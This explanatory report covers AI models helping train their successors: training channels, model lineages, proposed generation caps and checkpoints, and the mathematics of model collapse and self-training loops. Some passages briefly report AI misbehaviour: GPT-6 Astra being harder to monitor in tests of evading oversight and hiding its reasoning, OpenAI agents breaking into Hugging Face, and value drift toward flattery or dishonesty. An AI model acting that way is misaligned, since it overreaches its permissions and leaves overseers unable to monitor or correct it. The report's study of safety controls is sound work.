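# Limiting Generations When AI Models Help Train Their Own Successors

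## How does a model help train its successor?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Until a few years ago, people supplied nearly all the training text, grades for answers and code used to build one. Now existing models write some of the training text for new models, grade their answers and do part of the engineering. The new models then do the same for their successors, so a fault or habit in one model may pass down through later generations.

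Two proposed safety controls apply to a chain of models in which each helps train the next. One limits how many models may follow one another before developers return to a trusted starting point. The other requires each model to pass tests before it helps build the next. Judging either control requires knowing what each model passes on to the next and how.

### How developers train a model

Training a model means changing its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that its behaviour depends on. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or word fragment) in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction the training program shifts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it pretrained the larger of its two new models on 33 trillion tokens. Some of the text can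 be synthetic data, meaning that a model wrote it. OpenAI lists synthetic data among its sources of text for GPT-5.5 in the public summary of training content that it prepared under the EU's AI Act. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions.

All training after pretraining is called post-training. Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with the reply the developers want. The model learns to imitate these replies.

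In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes several attempts at a task instead of copying an example reply. A verifier scores the attempts, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. In mathematics or programming, the verifier can be a fixed rule or a set of test cases. An essay has to be judged, often by another model. Laboratories spend heavily on RL. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek reported that its RL budget was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining.

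Preference training starts from comparisons in which a person or a model has picked the better of two replies to the same prompt. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model to predict these choices, then uses it to score replies during RL. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and changes the weights so that the chosen reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. A setting, β, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to a frozen reference copy.

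A single model usually goes through several of these stages. OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, started as a base model and was trained with SFT, then DPO, then RL with automatically checkable rewards, according to the training histories in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026).

### Four channels of influence

An older model can help train its successor by writing training data. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document on the values and conduct it wants from them. Anthropic explained that Claude uses the constitution to write conversations where it is relevant, compose replies that fit the document's values, and rank possible replies. Anthropic can train future versions of Claude on all of this material.

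In distillation, the more direct form, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. To make DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then used more than ten teachers to train one student. The student writes its own attempts, and at every token the training program compares the student's probabilities for the entire vocabulary with a teacher's. DeepSeek minimises a weighted sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the student and each teacher, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This gives the student much more information than the teacher's finished sentences would, including the probability the teacher assigned to each word it did not choose.

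A model can also grade the answers used in training. For tasks that no rule can check, *DeepSeek-V4* describes dropping the conventional reward model, which needs a great deal of human annotation. Instead, DeepSeek prepared tasks with rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer, and the model in training scores its own attempts against them. RL improves its judging along with its answering. DeepSeek reports that this method needs only a small and varied set of human annotations, but using fewer annotations also means fewer checks from outside the model. Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, all from Chinese developers, also use rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, though *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that the documentation is often only partial.

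The idea of using a model as a grader predates these systems. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic began using on Claude in 2023, the model first learned to criticise and revise its own answers against written principles. AI feedback then replaced human feedback during reinforcement learning. Anthropic reported that the model received no human data on harmlessness.

Models can also both write a training example and grade the answers to it. In *Autodata* (2026), a model acting as challenger writes a question and its rubric, and a model acting as judge decides whether the pair would be useful for training a small student model, Qwen3.5-4B. Kimi, a model from the laboratory Moonshot, then marks the student's attempts. The judge's instructions favour rewriting a question if the student fails it every time because it lacks a fact. Reinforcement learning relies on differences between attempts,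 and there are none when every attempt fails.

A model can pass some of its weights directly to its successor. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, built its image-and-video model Keye-VL-2.0 around the visual encoder of Keye-VL-1.5, the component that turns pictures into numbers a language model can process. According to the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), the developers first froze that encoder and the language model and trained only the connector between them, then trained all the parts together. Reusing weights this way requires matching components, whereas text can pass between any two models. But the weights carry over everything the earlier training left in them, including anything nobody thought to check for.

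The remaining way a model helps is by doing research work. Researchers at OpenAI use GPT-5.6 to diagnose failures, tune training systems, run experiments and interpret the results, according to the company's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, ran the post-training of the smaller Luna model. It found the training settings, selected the processors, launched the job and checked that it was running properly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* includes a correction from Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training and Sol's task was to adapt it. Liu thought this might otherwise have taken two staff researchers an extra two weeks.

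Influence through research is the hardest to trace, because a model can shape its successor by choosing settings or fixing a bug, without contributing any training text. At its limit, this influence becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human input. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the field has not reached that point, although Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company was merging in May 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise states that people at the company still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

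### Three models in a row

Suppose a developer starts from one base model and produces models A, B and C in turn. A's text trains B, and B's text trains C. The developer can run this loop in two ways:

```
Reinitialisation                  Continual training

base + human examples -> A        base + human examples -> A
base + A's text       -> B        A    + A's text       -> B
base + B's text       -> C        B    + B's text       -> C
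```

A, B and C form a lineage, a chain or tree of models in which each helps train another. A generation is one such step, such as A to B, so C is two generations after A. Under reinitialisation, every round starts from the same original weights, and only data passes down. Under continual training, each round starts from the previous round's final weights, so C inherits every change training has made to the weights since the base model, as well as B's text.

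Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, built loops of both kinds. Their SFT loops restarted from the initial model at every cycle. Their main DPO loop continued from the latest model, using that model's replies as the chosen ones and the initial model's replies as the rejected ones. At each cycle they also reset the frozen reference copy to the model that cycle started from, so β limited how far the model could move in one cycle but not its total movement across cycles.

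An anchor is something that stays fixed across generations and that the loop cannot alter. In the left-hand column, the base model is an anchor. The human examples would be another if the developer added them to every round, but in the diagram only A learns from them directly, and C learns from a copy of a copy. A fixed set of test cases can also be an anchor. Some anchors are less independent of the models than they seem. For example, people wrote Claude's constitution, but Anthropic asked earlier Claude models for comments while drafting it.

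In practice, a model can have several parents, some of them from other companies. DeepSeek-V4 has many parents. Nvidia's AceReason 14B began as a base model, which was trained by distillation from DeepSeek's R1 and then with RL.

### What counts as one generation?

Developers use the word "generation" loosely. OpenAI identifies a generation by its version number, so GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna all belong to the same one. But Sol ran Luna's post-training, so a complete step from one model to another took place within a single product generation.

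Product names don't reliably distinguish one model from the next, either. In August 2026 OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol while the July version stayed in use in its coding tool Codex, and OpenAI's system card for the August updates distinguishes versions with the same name by month. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are two names for what Anthropic (2026) describes as two configurations of one new model. Predecessor and successor shared the name GPT-5.3-Codex when, according to Futurism's *Creation Myth*, OpenAI's team used early versions of the model to debug its own training.

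A training round can count as a generation too. The developers of a decision model set out its descent from Qwen3.8-27B in *GLiDE* (2026) as a sequence of formulas. There are four stages, and the third consists of five short rounds. Each round starts from its parent's weights, and the developers then average the result with the parent:

θ(r) = ½ [θ(r−1) + θ̃(r)]

Here θ(r−1) is the parent and θ̃(r) is the newly trained model, so averaging the two halves the change made in that round. One can count four generations from the base model to the finished system, or eight if each short round counts separately.

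In self-play, a generation is an even smaller unit of training. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) mentions SPIN, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues, as an example of self-improvement training. In SPIN, a model learns to distinguish human replies from those of its own previous iteration, then becomes the opponent for the next iteration. Each iteration is a generation in the sense of the diagram, and a developer may run several before anyone outside sees a model. A rule that allowed "three generations" would therefore permit very different amounts of training depending on whether it counted every iteration or only the models that outsiders see.

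### What can go wrong, and two ways to intervene

Later models in a lineage may make more mistakes, lose rare facts or repeat themselves. Researchers call a severe decline in quality of this kind model collapse. A model's values can also change, so that it becomes, for example, more flattering or less honest than the one before it. If nobody intended the change, it is called value drift. People may also become less able to follow how a model reaches its answers or how its developers' tools produced it.

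These failures can occur separately. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as a more capable model, and Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. OpenAI said the model still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require, but called the decline in monitorability serious. Whatever caused the decline, human understanding of the model fell as its capability rose.

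Values can shift while quality appears to hold. In the continual DPO loop of Roe and colleagues, some traits grew stronger while the answers remained mostly coherent. Conversely, a student could lose half of its teacher's rare vocabulary and remain just as honest. People can also fall behind in reviewing work even when it is sound. Many Anthropic staff judge Claude's code to be about as good as human code there, yet Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much code. In the company's worst case, values shift and people fall behind together, with misalignment "growing more frequent but less understood" as models build their successors. A benchmark of correct answers would detect a fall in quality but could miss a shift in values or people falling behind.

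A cap limits how many generations, or how much change, may occur before the loop must stop or return to an anchor. In the example above, a cap of one generation would let A train B but not let B train C, even if B is flawless. A checkpoint is a stop between generations at which a model must pass tests before it may help make the next. (Engineers also use "checkpoint" for a file of saved weights, which is better called a saved model.) With a checkpoint instead of a cap, B could train C if it passed, and the lineage could continue for as long as each new model passed. Enforcing a cap requires an agreed way of counting but no ability to recognise faults, whereas a checkpoint can stop a faulty model only if its tests detect the fault.

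Both ideas resemble measures that researchers have proposed or companies have adopted. Roe and colleagues suggest a cap on the number of DPO cycles that build on consecutive saved models. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, a change it announced after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. This requirement is closer to a checkpoint, though it applies during a model's own training rather than when the model starts to help build another.

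## When does training on a predecessor's output make models collapse?

The term "model collapse" became widely known through a paper in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare cases in the tails of the distribution it is learning. In late collapse, its outputs cover a narrow range and hardly resemble the original data.

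Their mathematical results concern a loop run under "replace", where each generation trains only on the newest model's output and the developer discards all earlier data. Under "accumulate", the developer keeps the earlier data, including the original human data, and adds the new output to it. Much of the research since 2024 compares the two, and the choice between them affects collapse far more than the number of generations does.

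### How rare cases disappear

If a place name appears once in a corpus of a million words, a model that learned the word frequencies perfectly would give the name a probability of one in a million. If the model then writes a million words for its successor, the chance that the name appears nowhere in them is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. When that happens, a successor trained only on those words gives the name a probability of zero and will never write it for the model after that.

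The name might instead appear twice by chance, which would double its probability. But a later generation can still lose it, and a lost word never comes back. Every surviving word faces that risk again in each generation, so the losses accumulate. Shumailov and colleagues showed that under replace this process ends, with probability one, in a model that only ever produces one output. The chance of ending on any particular output equals that output's probability in the original data.

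Collapse can happen even when every model learns its training data perfectly. Real networks add two more kinds of error. A network may be unable to represent the true distribution, just as a single bell curve can't match data with two humps. Training may also miss the best fit that the network could represent. Either error can speed up collapse or partly offset it.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that a word which occurs c times in the original data survives k generations with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−c/k). For a word that occurs once, this guarantees only a 9.5% chance of surviving ten generations. A word that occurs 100 times is almost certain to survive ten generations and has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100. How long a word lasts therefore grows roughly in proportion to its count in the original data.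 They model language as a list of word frequencies, without grammar or meaning, so their result describes only the part of collapse that comes from sampling.

### A bell curve that narrows

The same thing happens to quantities that vary continuously, such as people's heights. Suppose each generation fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to n samples, then draws n new samples from the fitted curve for the next generation. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. Its estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. That mean always lies closer to the samples, by this measure, than the true mean does, so the estimate comes out slightly too small. On average it is (n − 1)/n of the true value, and the shortfall compounds:

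expected variance after k generations = ((n − 1)/n)^k × original variance

With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average. About 61% remains after 50 generations and 37% after 100.

The standard correction for this bias is to divide by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant from one generation to the next. Shumailov and colleagues used the corrected estimate in their theorem, and the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one. This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor. The factor averages one, but a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. The variance therefore shrinks in almost every run, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average from falling. For the same reason, the figures of 61% and 37% overstate how much variance a typical run keeps under maximum likelihood,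 which is about 37% after 50 generations and 13% after 100.

Larger samples slow collapse. Suresh and colleagues found that, with n samples per generation, the chance that the standard deviation still exceeds a small value ε after k generations falls roughly as (1/ε) × exp(−k/4n). Because k and n appear only as a ratio, drawing ten times as many samples makes the same decline take ten times as many generations. A developer who drew a million samples each time would need roughly a million generations to lose the spread, provided the estimates were close to the best possible.

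Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, proved that the variance collapses under replace even if the sample grows by the same amount every generation. Each generation loses about 1/n of the remaining variance, where n is the sample size. If the sample grows by 100 each time, the losses are 1/100 + 1/200 + 1/300 and so on, which add up without limit. If the sample size instead grows with the square of the generation number, the losses have a finite total and some of the variance survives.

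### The first language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They finetuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between (lower is better). Finetuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next generation on the resulting artificial dataset, which was as large as the original. They ran each experiment five times.

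With no original data after the first generation, the models still learned part of the task, but their performance fell by what the paper puts at 20 to 28 perplexity points. When the researchers trained for ten passes over the data instead of five and mixed in a random 10% of the original data at every generation, performance declined only slightly.

The text changed a good deal in the first setting. The model trained on real data continued a passage about medieval church towers with more or less relevant remarks on revival architecture. By generation nine, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Penalising repeated phrases did not help and roughly doubled perplexity.

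This is much faster than the million generations of the bell-curve example. The small dataset and small model account for some of the difference. Another likely cause is that the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it drops rare wording at every step by design and not only by chance. The experiment is good evidence that a loop without human data can ruin a small model within ten generations, but a poor guide to how fast that would happen with ordinary random sampling.

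### What happens if developers keep the old data?

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected to the assumption, made in an earlier version (2023) of the work by Shumailov and colleagues, that each generation's data replace all earlier data. They argued that human text stays on the internet when a new model comes out.

They made the point with linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. The first model learns its weights from real examples, whose answers contain random noise. It then produces answers for the same inputs, again with noise, and the next model learns from those. The noise in one batch of answers introduces an average squared error of e. Under replace, each model's weights equal its predecessor's plus an error of this size, and because the errors are independent, their squares add up. Under accumulate,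 generation k trains on k equal batches, so the noise in the newest batch moves the weights only 1/k as much and adds e/k² to the squared error.

```
Replace:     error after k generations = e × k
Accumulate:  error after k generations = e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/k²)

< e × π²/6, or about 1.64e
```

After 100 generations, the error is 100e if the developer replaces the data and about 1.63e if the developer accumulates them.

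Ott strengthened these results by allowing new inputs at every step, where Gerstgrasser and colleagues had reused the same ones, and by proving what happens in individual runs as well as on average. With probability one, the weights drift without limit under replace and converge under accumulate. Averages alone can mislead here. For the bell curve under replace, the expected distance from the original distribution grows to infinity, yet almost every run settles on some fixed value, with no spread left around it.

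A model under accumulate settles near the estimate that the first generation formed from the human data, including that estimate's mistakes. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, calculated how close it stays for the bell curve. If the loop starts with n real samples and no more are added, the squared error of the estimated mean never exceeds twice the value that n real samples would normally give. The expected variance never falls below (1 − 2/n) times the true value. With 100 real samples, the expected variance is therefore at least 98% of the true value after any number of generations, compared with 37% after 100 generations under replace.

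Training on all accumulated data makes each round larger than the last. A developer can get much of the benefit of accumulation without this growth by drawing a training set of fixed size from all the data, as long as the oldest data stay in the pool. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) simulated a hundred runs of 500 generations, with training sets of only ten samples. When each generation drew its samples from the last few models, collapse to a single output took longer but still happened. When it drew the same number from all past models, only one of the hundred runs collapsed.

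### How much new human data is enough?

Developers who collect text from the web get new human writing each time, mixed with an unknown amount of model output. Turgeman and Tirer studied this case. In their setup, every new batch contains some real samples and some generated by the current model. The developer cannot tell them apart and adds them all to one growing pool. Turgeman and Tirer count collapse as avoided only if the estimates converge on the true distribution, which is a stricter requirement than bounded error.

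The estimates converge if a certain sum over all rounds is infinite, and don't if it is finite. Each round adds the share of real data in the new batch, multiplied by the fraction of the whole pool that the batch makes up. With batches of equal size, the batch at round t makes up about 1/t of the pool. Any fixed real share r then gives a sum of r/t, which grows without limit, so even 1% real data is enough. The real share can even shrink towards zero, if it does so slowly. A share that falls like 1/ln t (about 11% by round 10,000) is enough, but one that falls like 1/√t (about 1% by then) is not.

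The criterion concerns an infinite number of rounds, and convergence can be very slow. When less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the error shrinks at the same rate as with purely real data, though from a higher level. Once the synthetic share passes half, the rate gets worse. Halving the squared error requires 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10^15 times as much when 99% is. No developer will ever collect that much, so in practice a loop with 1% human data behaves like one with none. In the simulations, which started with 20 real samples and added ten more per round, a synthetic share of 90% made the error rise by 25% before it began to fall.

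Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image model repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Whenever each batch contained a fixed share of real images, the model's score for image quality and variety stayed better than its starting value. With no new real images, the score never improved, but it did not get steadily worse. These results fit their mathematics, but at high synthetic shares improvement stopped after a while, which does not fit. They suggest that the simple model and training method may be the cause.

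That image model was a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analyses loops of such models in which data does not accumulate. A share r of each generation's training data is fresh real data, and the rest comes from the newest model. Mixing in the real data multiplies the existing divergence from the truth by (1 − r)², so after m generations an error shrinks to (1 − r)^(2m) of its original size. With 10% real data, about 12% of an error remains after ten generations, and with 50%, about a millionth remains.

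This discounting formula holds when each generation's new errors are small and their total over all generations is finite. If every generation adds at least some minimum amount of error, fresh data keep old errors from accumulating, but the divergence never vanishes. A simulation using a distribution made of several clusters illustrates this. After 20 generations, the samples had scattered widely with 10% fresh data but stayed in the clusters with 90%. A test that only looked for shrinking variety would have missed this damage, because the samples spread out instead of narrowing.

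Evidence is weaker for language models trained on partly synthetic data. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, finetuned Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on five tasks for one to three rounds, with up to half of the examples written by an earlier version of the model and left unfiltered. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on school mathematics after one round fell from 24.1% with no synthetic data to 22.8% with a 20% share, 19.3% with 30% and 14.2% with 50%. Declines were statistically significant on all five tasks at 30% but on none at 20%. Larger models lost a smaller fraction of their accuracy.

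However, the paper gives two different values for an important number. In its results over several rounds, the same model on the same task with the same 30% share scores 23.8% after the first round, not 19.3%, and then 21.3% and 18.9%. Du and colleagues argue that a model's confidence becomes unreliable one round before its accuracy drops, which would make confidence a useful early warning. The argument depends on the 23.8% figure. If 19.3% is correct, confidence and accuracy deteriorated together. It is therefore hard to rely on this study for either the warning sign or a "safe" share of 20%.

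### A collapse caused by repeated random numbers

In several experiments, language models produced repeated phrases within ten generations, although estimates based on sampling error alone suggest that collapse should be slow. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced one kind of fast collapse to a setting in the text-generation software.

The researchers worked with eight base models of one to four billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 short openings from Wikipedia, a quality filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and the researchers finetuned a fresh copy of the original weights on those 2,100. This setup is reinitialisation under the replace regime. They measured variety as the fraction of four-word sequences in the output that were unique.

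To pick each next token, vLLM, the program Liu and Han used, draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of model probability to random number. This favors tokens with very small random numbers. The seed determines the sequence of random numbers, so if a developer sets one seed for a whole batch, vLLM favors the same tokens at the same positions in every continuation. Finetuning on that text makes those tokens more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, vLLM picks the same tokens again, in more of the continuations, and finetuning raises their probability further.

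Liu and Han separated the two parts of this process by running two models under four seed rules. The figures give the fraction of unique four-word sequences at the start and after three generations:

| Seed rule | Same random numbers across the batch | Same random numbers every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed, reused | Yes | Yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
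| One seed, changed each generation | Yes | No | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| A separate seed for each prompt, reused | No | Yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| A separate seed for each prompt, changed each generation | No | No | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

Fast collapse required both conditions. Seven of the eight models fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 within three generations with one reused seed, but all seven stayed at 0.98 or above with separate, changing seeds. Changing a shared seed every generation was safer than reusing it, but in two of three longer runs, a single phrase had still spread to 15% and 30% of the samples by generation eight. At a lower temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable tokens, the reused seed did not cause this damage in the two models tested.

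The damage also ends up in the weights, so correcting the seed late in a lineage does not undo what earlier generations learned. When Liu and Han gave each prompt to the third-generation StableLM-2-1.6B model its own seed, variety recovered to 0.82, but the phrase that had filled every sample still appeared in 46% of samples.

Removing the reused seed did not stop the models from degrading. Five of the eight drifted slowly, and after three generations their perplexity was between a third higher and about twice as high as at the start. The other three became incoherent. Granite-3.3-2B produced word salad by the second generation and strings of brackets and punctuation by the third, while two Qwen models more slowly began producing word lists and switching languages. The count of unique sequences stayed high throughout because nonsense can be varied, but perplexity reflected the change.

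Most conditions in the study had a single run, and all the models were small. However, Liu and Han found the same seeding pattern in a published collapse experiment by Kazdan and colleagues, where three quarters of the rows released for one iteration were texts that each occurred 54 to 60 times. They could not determine how much of that experiment's reported behaviour came from the seed. A reused seed also cannot easily explain the 2024 result of Shumailov and colleagues, who used beam search, which normally uses no random numbers.

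### Why the number of generations is a poor measure

Fifty generations can mean almost total collapse or almost none. For the bell curve, the formulas above give:

| Loop | Expected variance left after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| Replace, 10 samples per generation | 0.5% |
| Replace, 100 samples per generation | 61% |
| Replace, 10,000 samples per generation | 99.5% |
| Accumulate, starting from 100 real samples | At least 98% |

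A limit on generations would also help more in some loops than in others. In the regression example under replace, stopping at generation five instead of 100 cuts the error from 100e to 5e. Under accumulate, the error reaches 1.46e by generation five and cannot exceed 1.64e, so stopping there prevents very little. With a reused seed, even a limit of three generations would come too late.

Judging the risk of collapse in an actual lineage would require knowing how much data each generation produces, whether earlier data stay in the pool, how much new human data comes in and how the software samples the text. It would also require knowing what the developer throws away, because the formulas assume training on unfiltered output and a good verifier can change the result.

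## Why do some self-training loops keep improving while others stall?

A student model can outperform its teacher even when the two have the same size and design and the student learns only from the teacher's output. Researchers found this in image classifiers in 2018, and several later methods repeat the process to make a language model improve on itself. Most of these loops gain less with each round, and some later lose what they gained. How long the gains last depends largely on the method used to separate good output from bad.

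### Students that beat their teachers

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained a network to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-100 into 100 categories. They then trained an identical network, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the first one's predictions, and used that network as the teacher for the next. Each student in this chain was trained on its teacher's full probabilities instead of the correct labels. For a photograph labelled "wolf", those probabilities might be 80% wolf, 15% fox and 5% everything else.

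The researchers built such chains with four sizes of network. The figures are error rates on test photographs, in per cent:

| Parameters | Original teacher | First student | Second student | Third student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25 | 17.61 | 17.22 | 16.59 |
| 16.1 million | 17.69 | 16.62 | 16.44 | 16.72 |
| 22.4 million | 17.16 | 16.26 | 16.30 | 15.50 |
| 50.4 million | 16.87 | 16.13 | 16.13 | not trained |

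The first student beat its teacher in every chain, by 0.64 to 1.07 percentage points. The results for later students are erratic, and chance could explain much of the variation. When the researchers trained another first student for the smallest network from a different random start, its error was 16.95% instead of 17.61%. That 0.66-point difference is larger than any improvement from the first student to the second. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one round helps on this task, but weak evidence about the second and third rounds. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten categories, the first student of the largest network did slightly worse than its teacher.

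Part of the benefit comes from the information the probabilities contain about similar categories, such as wolves and foxes. But when Furlanello and colleagues randomly shuffled the probabilities of every category except the teacher's top choice, all four students still beat their teachers, though by a smaller margin.

A chain may also be a poor use of computing time. Furlanello and colleagues got their lowest errors by averaging the predictions of several generations. But *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that an average of networks trained independently from scratch did better than this kind of average on CIFAR-10.

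### Why a few rounds help and further rounds hurt

In self-distillation, the teacher and student have the same design, and the loop receives no new information about the task. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) showed how it can still help. In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, they proved that every round strengthens regularisation. Regularisation is any pressure towards simpler functions, which keeps a model from fitting the noise in its training data.

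They studied regression with K training examples. The model is the smoothest function whose average squared error on the labels is no more than a tolerance ε. Its predictions then replace the labels, and the next model is fitted in the same way, with the same ε. One can split the labels into K patterns, some smooth and some jagged. If z is the strength of a pattern, one round changes it to

new z = z × d / (c + d)

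where d is large for smooth patterns and small for jagged ones, and c is a positive number that makes the error exactly ε. Because c is positive, every pattern shrinks in every round, and jagged patterns shrink fastest. With c = 0.1, a smooth pattern with d = 1 keeps 91% of its strength in one round and a jagged one with d = 0.1 keeps 50%. After five rounds at the same c, they keep 62% and 3%. In fact c rises as the labels shrink, so the later rounds remove even more.

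Noise is mostly jagged, so the first rounds remove more noise than signal and the model gets better. Later rounds have little noise left to remove and wear away the signal, which is underfitting. Eventually the labels are so small that a function equal to zero everywhere is within the tolerance. The smoothest solution is then zero, and every later model is zero too. Mobahi and colleagues proved that this cannot happen before a certain number of rounds:

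guaranteed rounds = (typical label size / typical tolerated error − 1) / κ

Both typical sizes are root mean squares, so the tolerated error is √ε. The ratio κ is the largest d divided by the smallest. If the labels are ten times the tolerated error and κ is 3, the formula guarantees three rounds, though the actual number may be higher.

In their demonstration, they fitted 11 noisy points from a sine curve. Self-distillation improved the fit at first and then flattened it, and the solution collapsed after the third round. They also trained chains of image classifiers, using a setup that needed little enough computation to run more than ten rounds, compared with at most three in the chains of Furlanello and colleagues. Accuracy on the original training labels fell with each round, while accuracy on new photographs rose and then declined. The theorem applies only approximately to neural networks,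 and most closely to very wide ones, but the classifiers behaved as it predicts.

This loop declines because each round simplifies the function and nothing restores the lost detail. This differs from the loss of rare words through sampling, because each student here sees its teacher's exact predictions for every training example, so no information disappears by chance.

### Self-play under fixed rules

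AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Its network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who will win. A search program uses these estimates to look several moves ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network would alone. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its move estimates are closer to the moves the search chose and its forecasts are closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides the next search.

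AlphaZero trained without any example games from human players. It still reached a higher rating than the other leading programs in chess, shogi and Go, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning. It won while examining far fewer positions than its chess opponent, Stockfish. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero evaluated 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish.

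The rules of the game give AlphaZero a fixed standard for judging its play. They stay the same however much the network changes, so if it misjudges a position, it eventually loses games as a result. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right, because the opponent improves as fast as the player. Language-model loops usually lack one or both of these advantages. Few chatbot requests have an outcome as clear as a win or a loss, and a model that writes its own exercises may stop producing useful ones.

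### SPIN and the limit of a fixed dataset

The self-play method SPIN gives a language model a fixed target instead of fixed rules. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) started with a seven-billion-parameter model that had already gone through supervised finetuning. In each round, the latest model answered 50,000 prompts from its finetuning dataset and was then trained to favour the dataset's replies over its own.

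The average score on six benchmarks started at 58.14 and rose for four rounds, by 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points. The mathematics of the method explains why the gains shrink. Under ideal training, the probability of a reply changes in each round according to

new p ∝ p × (p_data / p)^(1/λ)

where p_data is how often the dataset would give that reply and λ limits the size of the step. Suppose λ is 2 and the model gives a reply a quarter as often as the dataset does. Before rescaling, the ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.5 in one round and to 0.71 in the next. Once the model matches the dataset, nothing changes any more. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed dataset sets a ceiling.

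Some of the levelling off also came from settings they chose, which slowed the last rounds. They cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the third and fourth rounds, and in the fourth they raised β, which keeps the model close to its reference copy, from 0.1 to 5. The model could still improve when given new information. When they then trained the final model with DPO on about 62,000 new comparisons graded by GPT-4, its average rose by another 0.89 points, more than in the last round of self-play.

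The paper calls the dataset human-annotated but also notes that OpenAI's Turbo models generated the dialogues. Another model's writing therefore set the upper limit in this experiment. It still worked as a fixed reference because nothing in the loop could change it.

### Models that grade themselves

Self-rewarding training removes the fixed replies, and the model's own grades take their place. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, first finetuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good replies and 1,630 examples of grading. The resulting model wrote four replies to each new prompt and gave each a score out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies became a pair for DPO, which produced the next model. The researchers did this twice, so they had three models to compare:

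| Measure | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average length of reply | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
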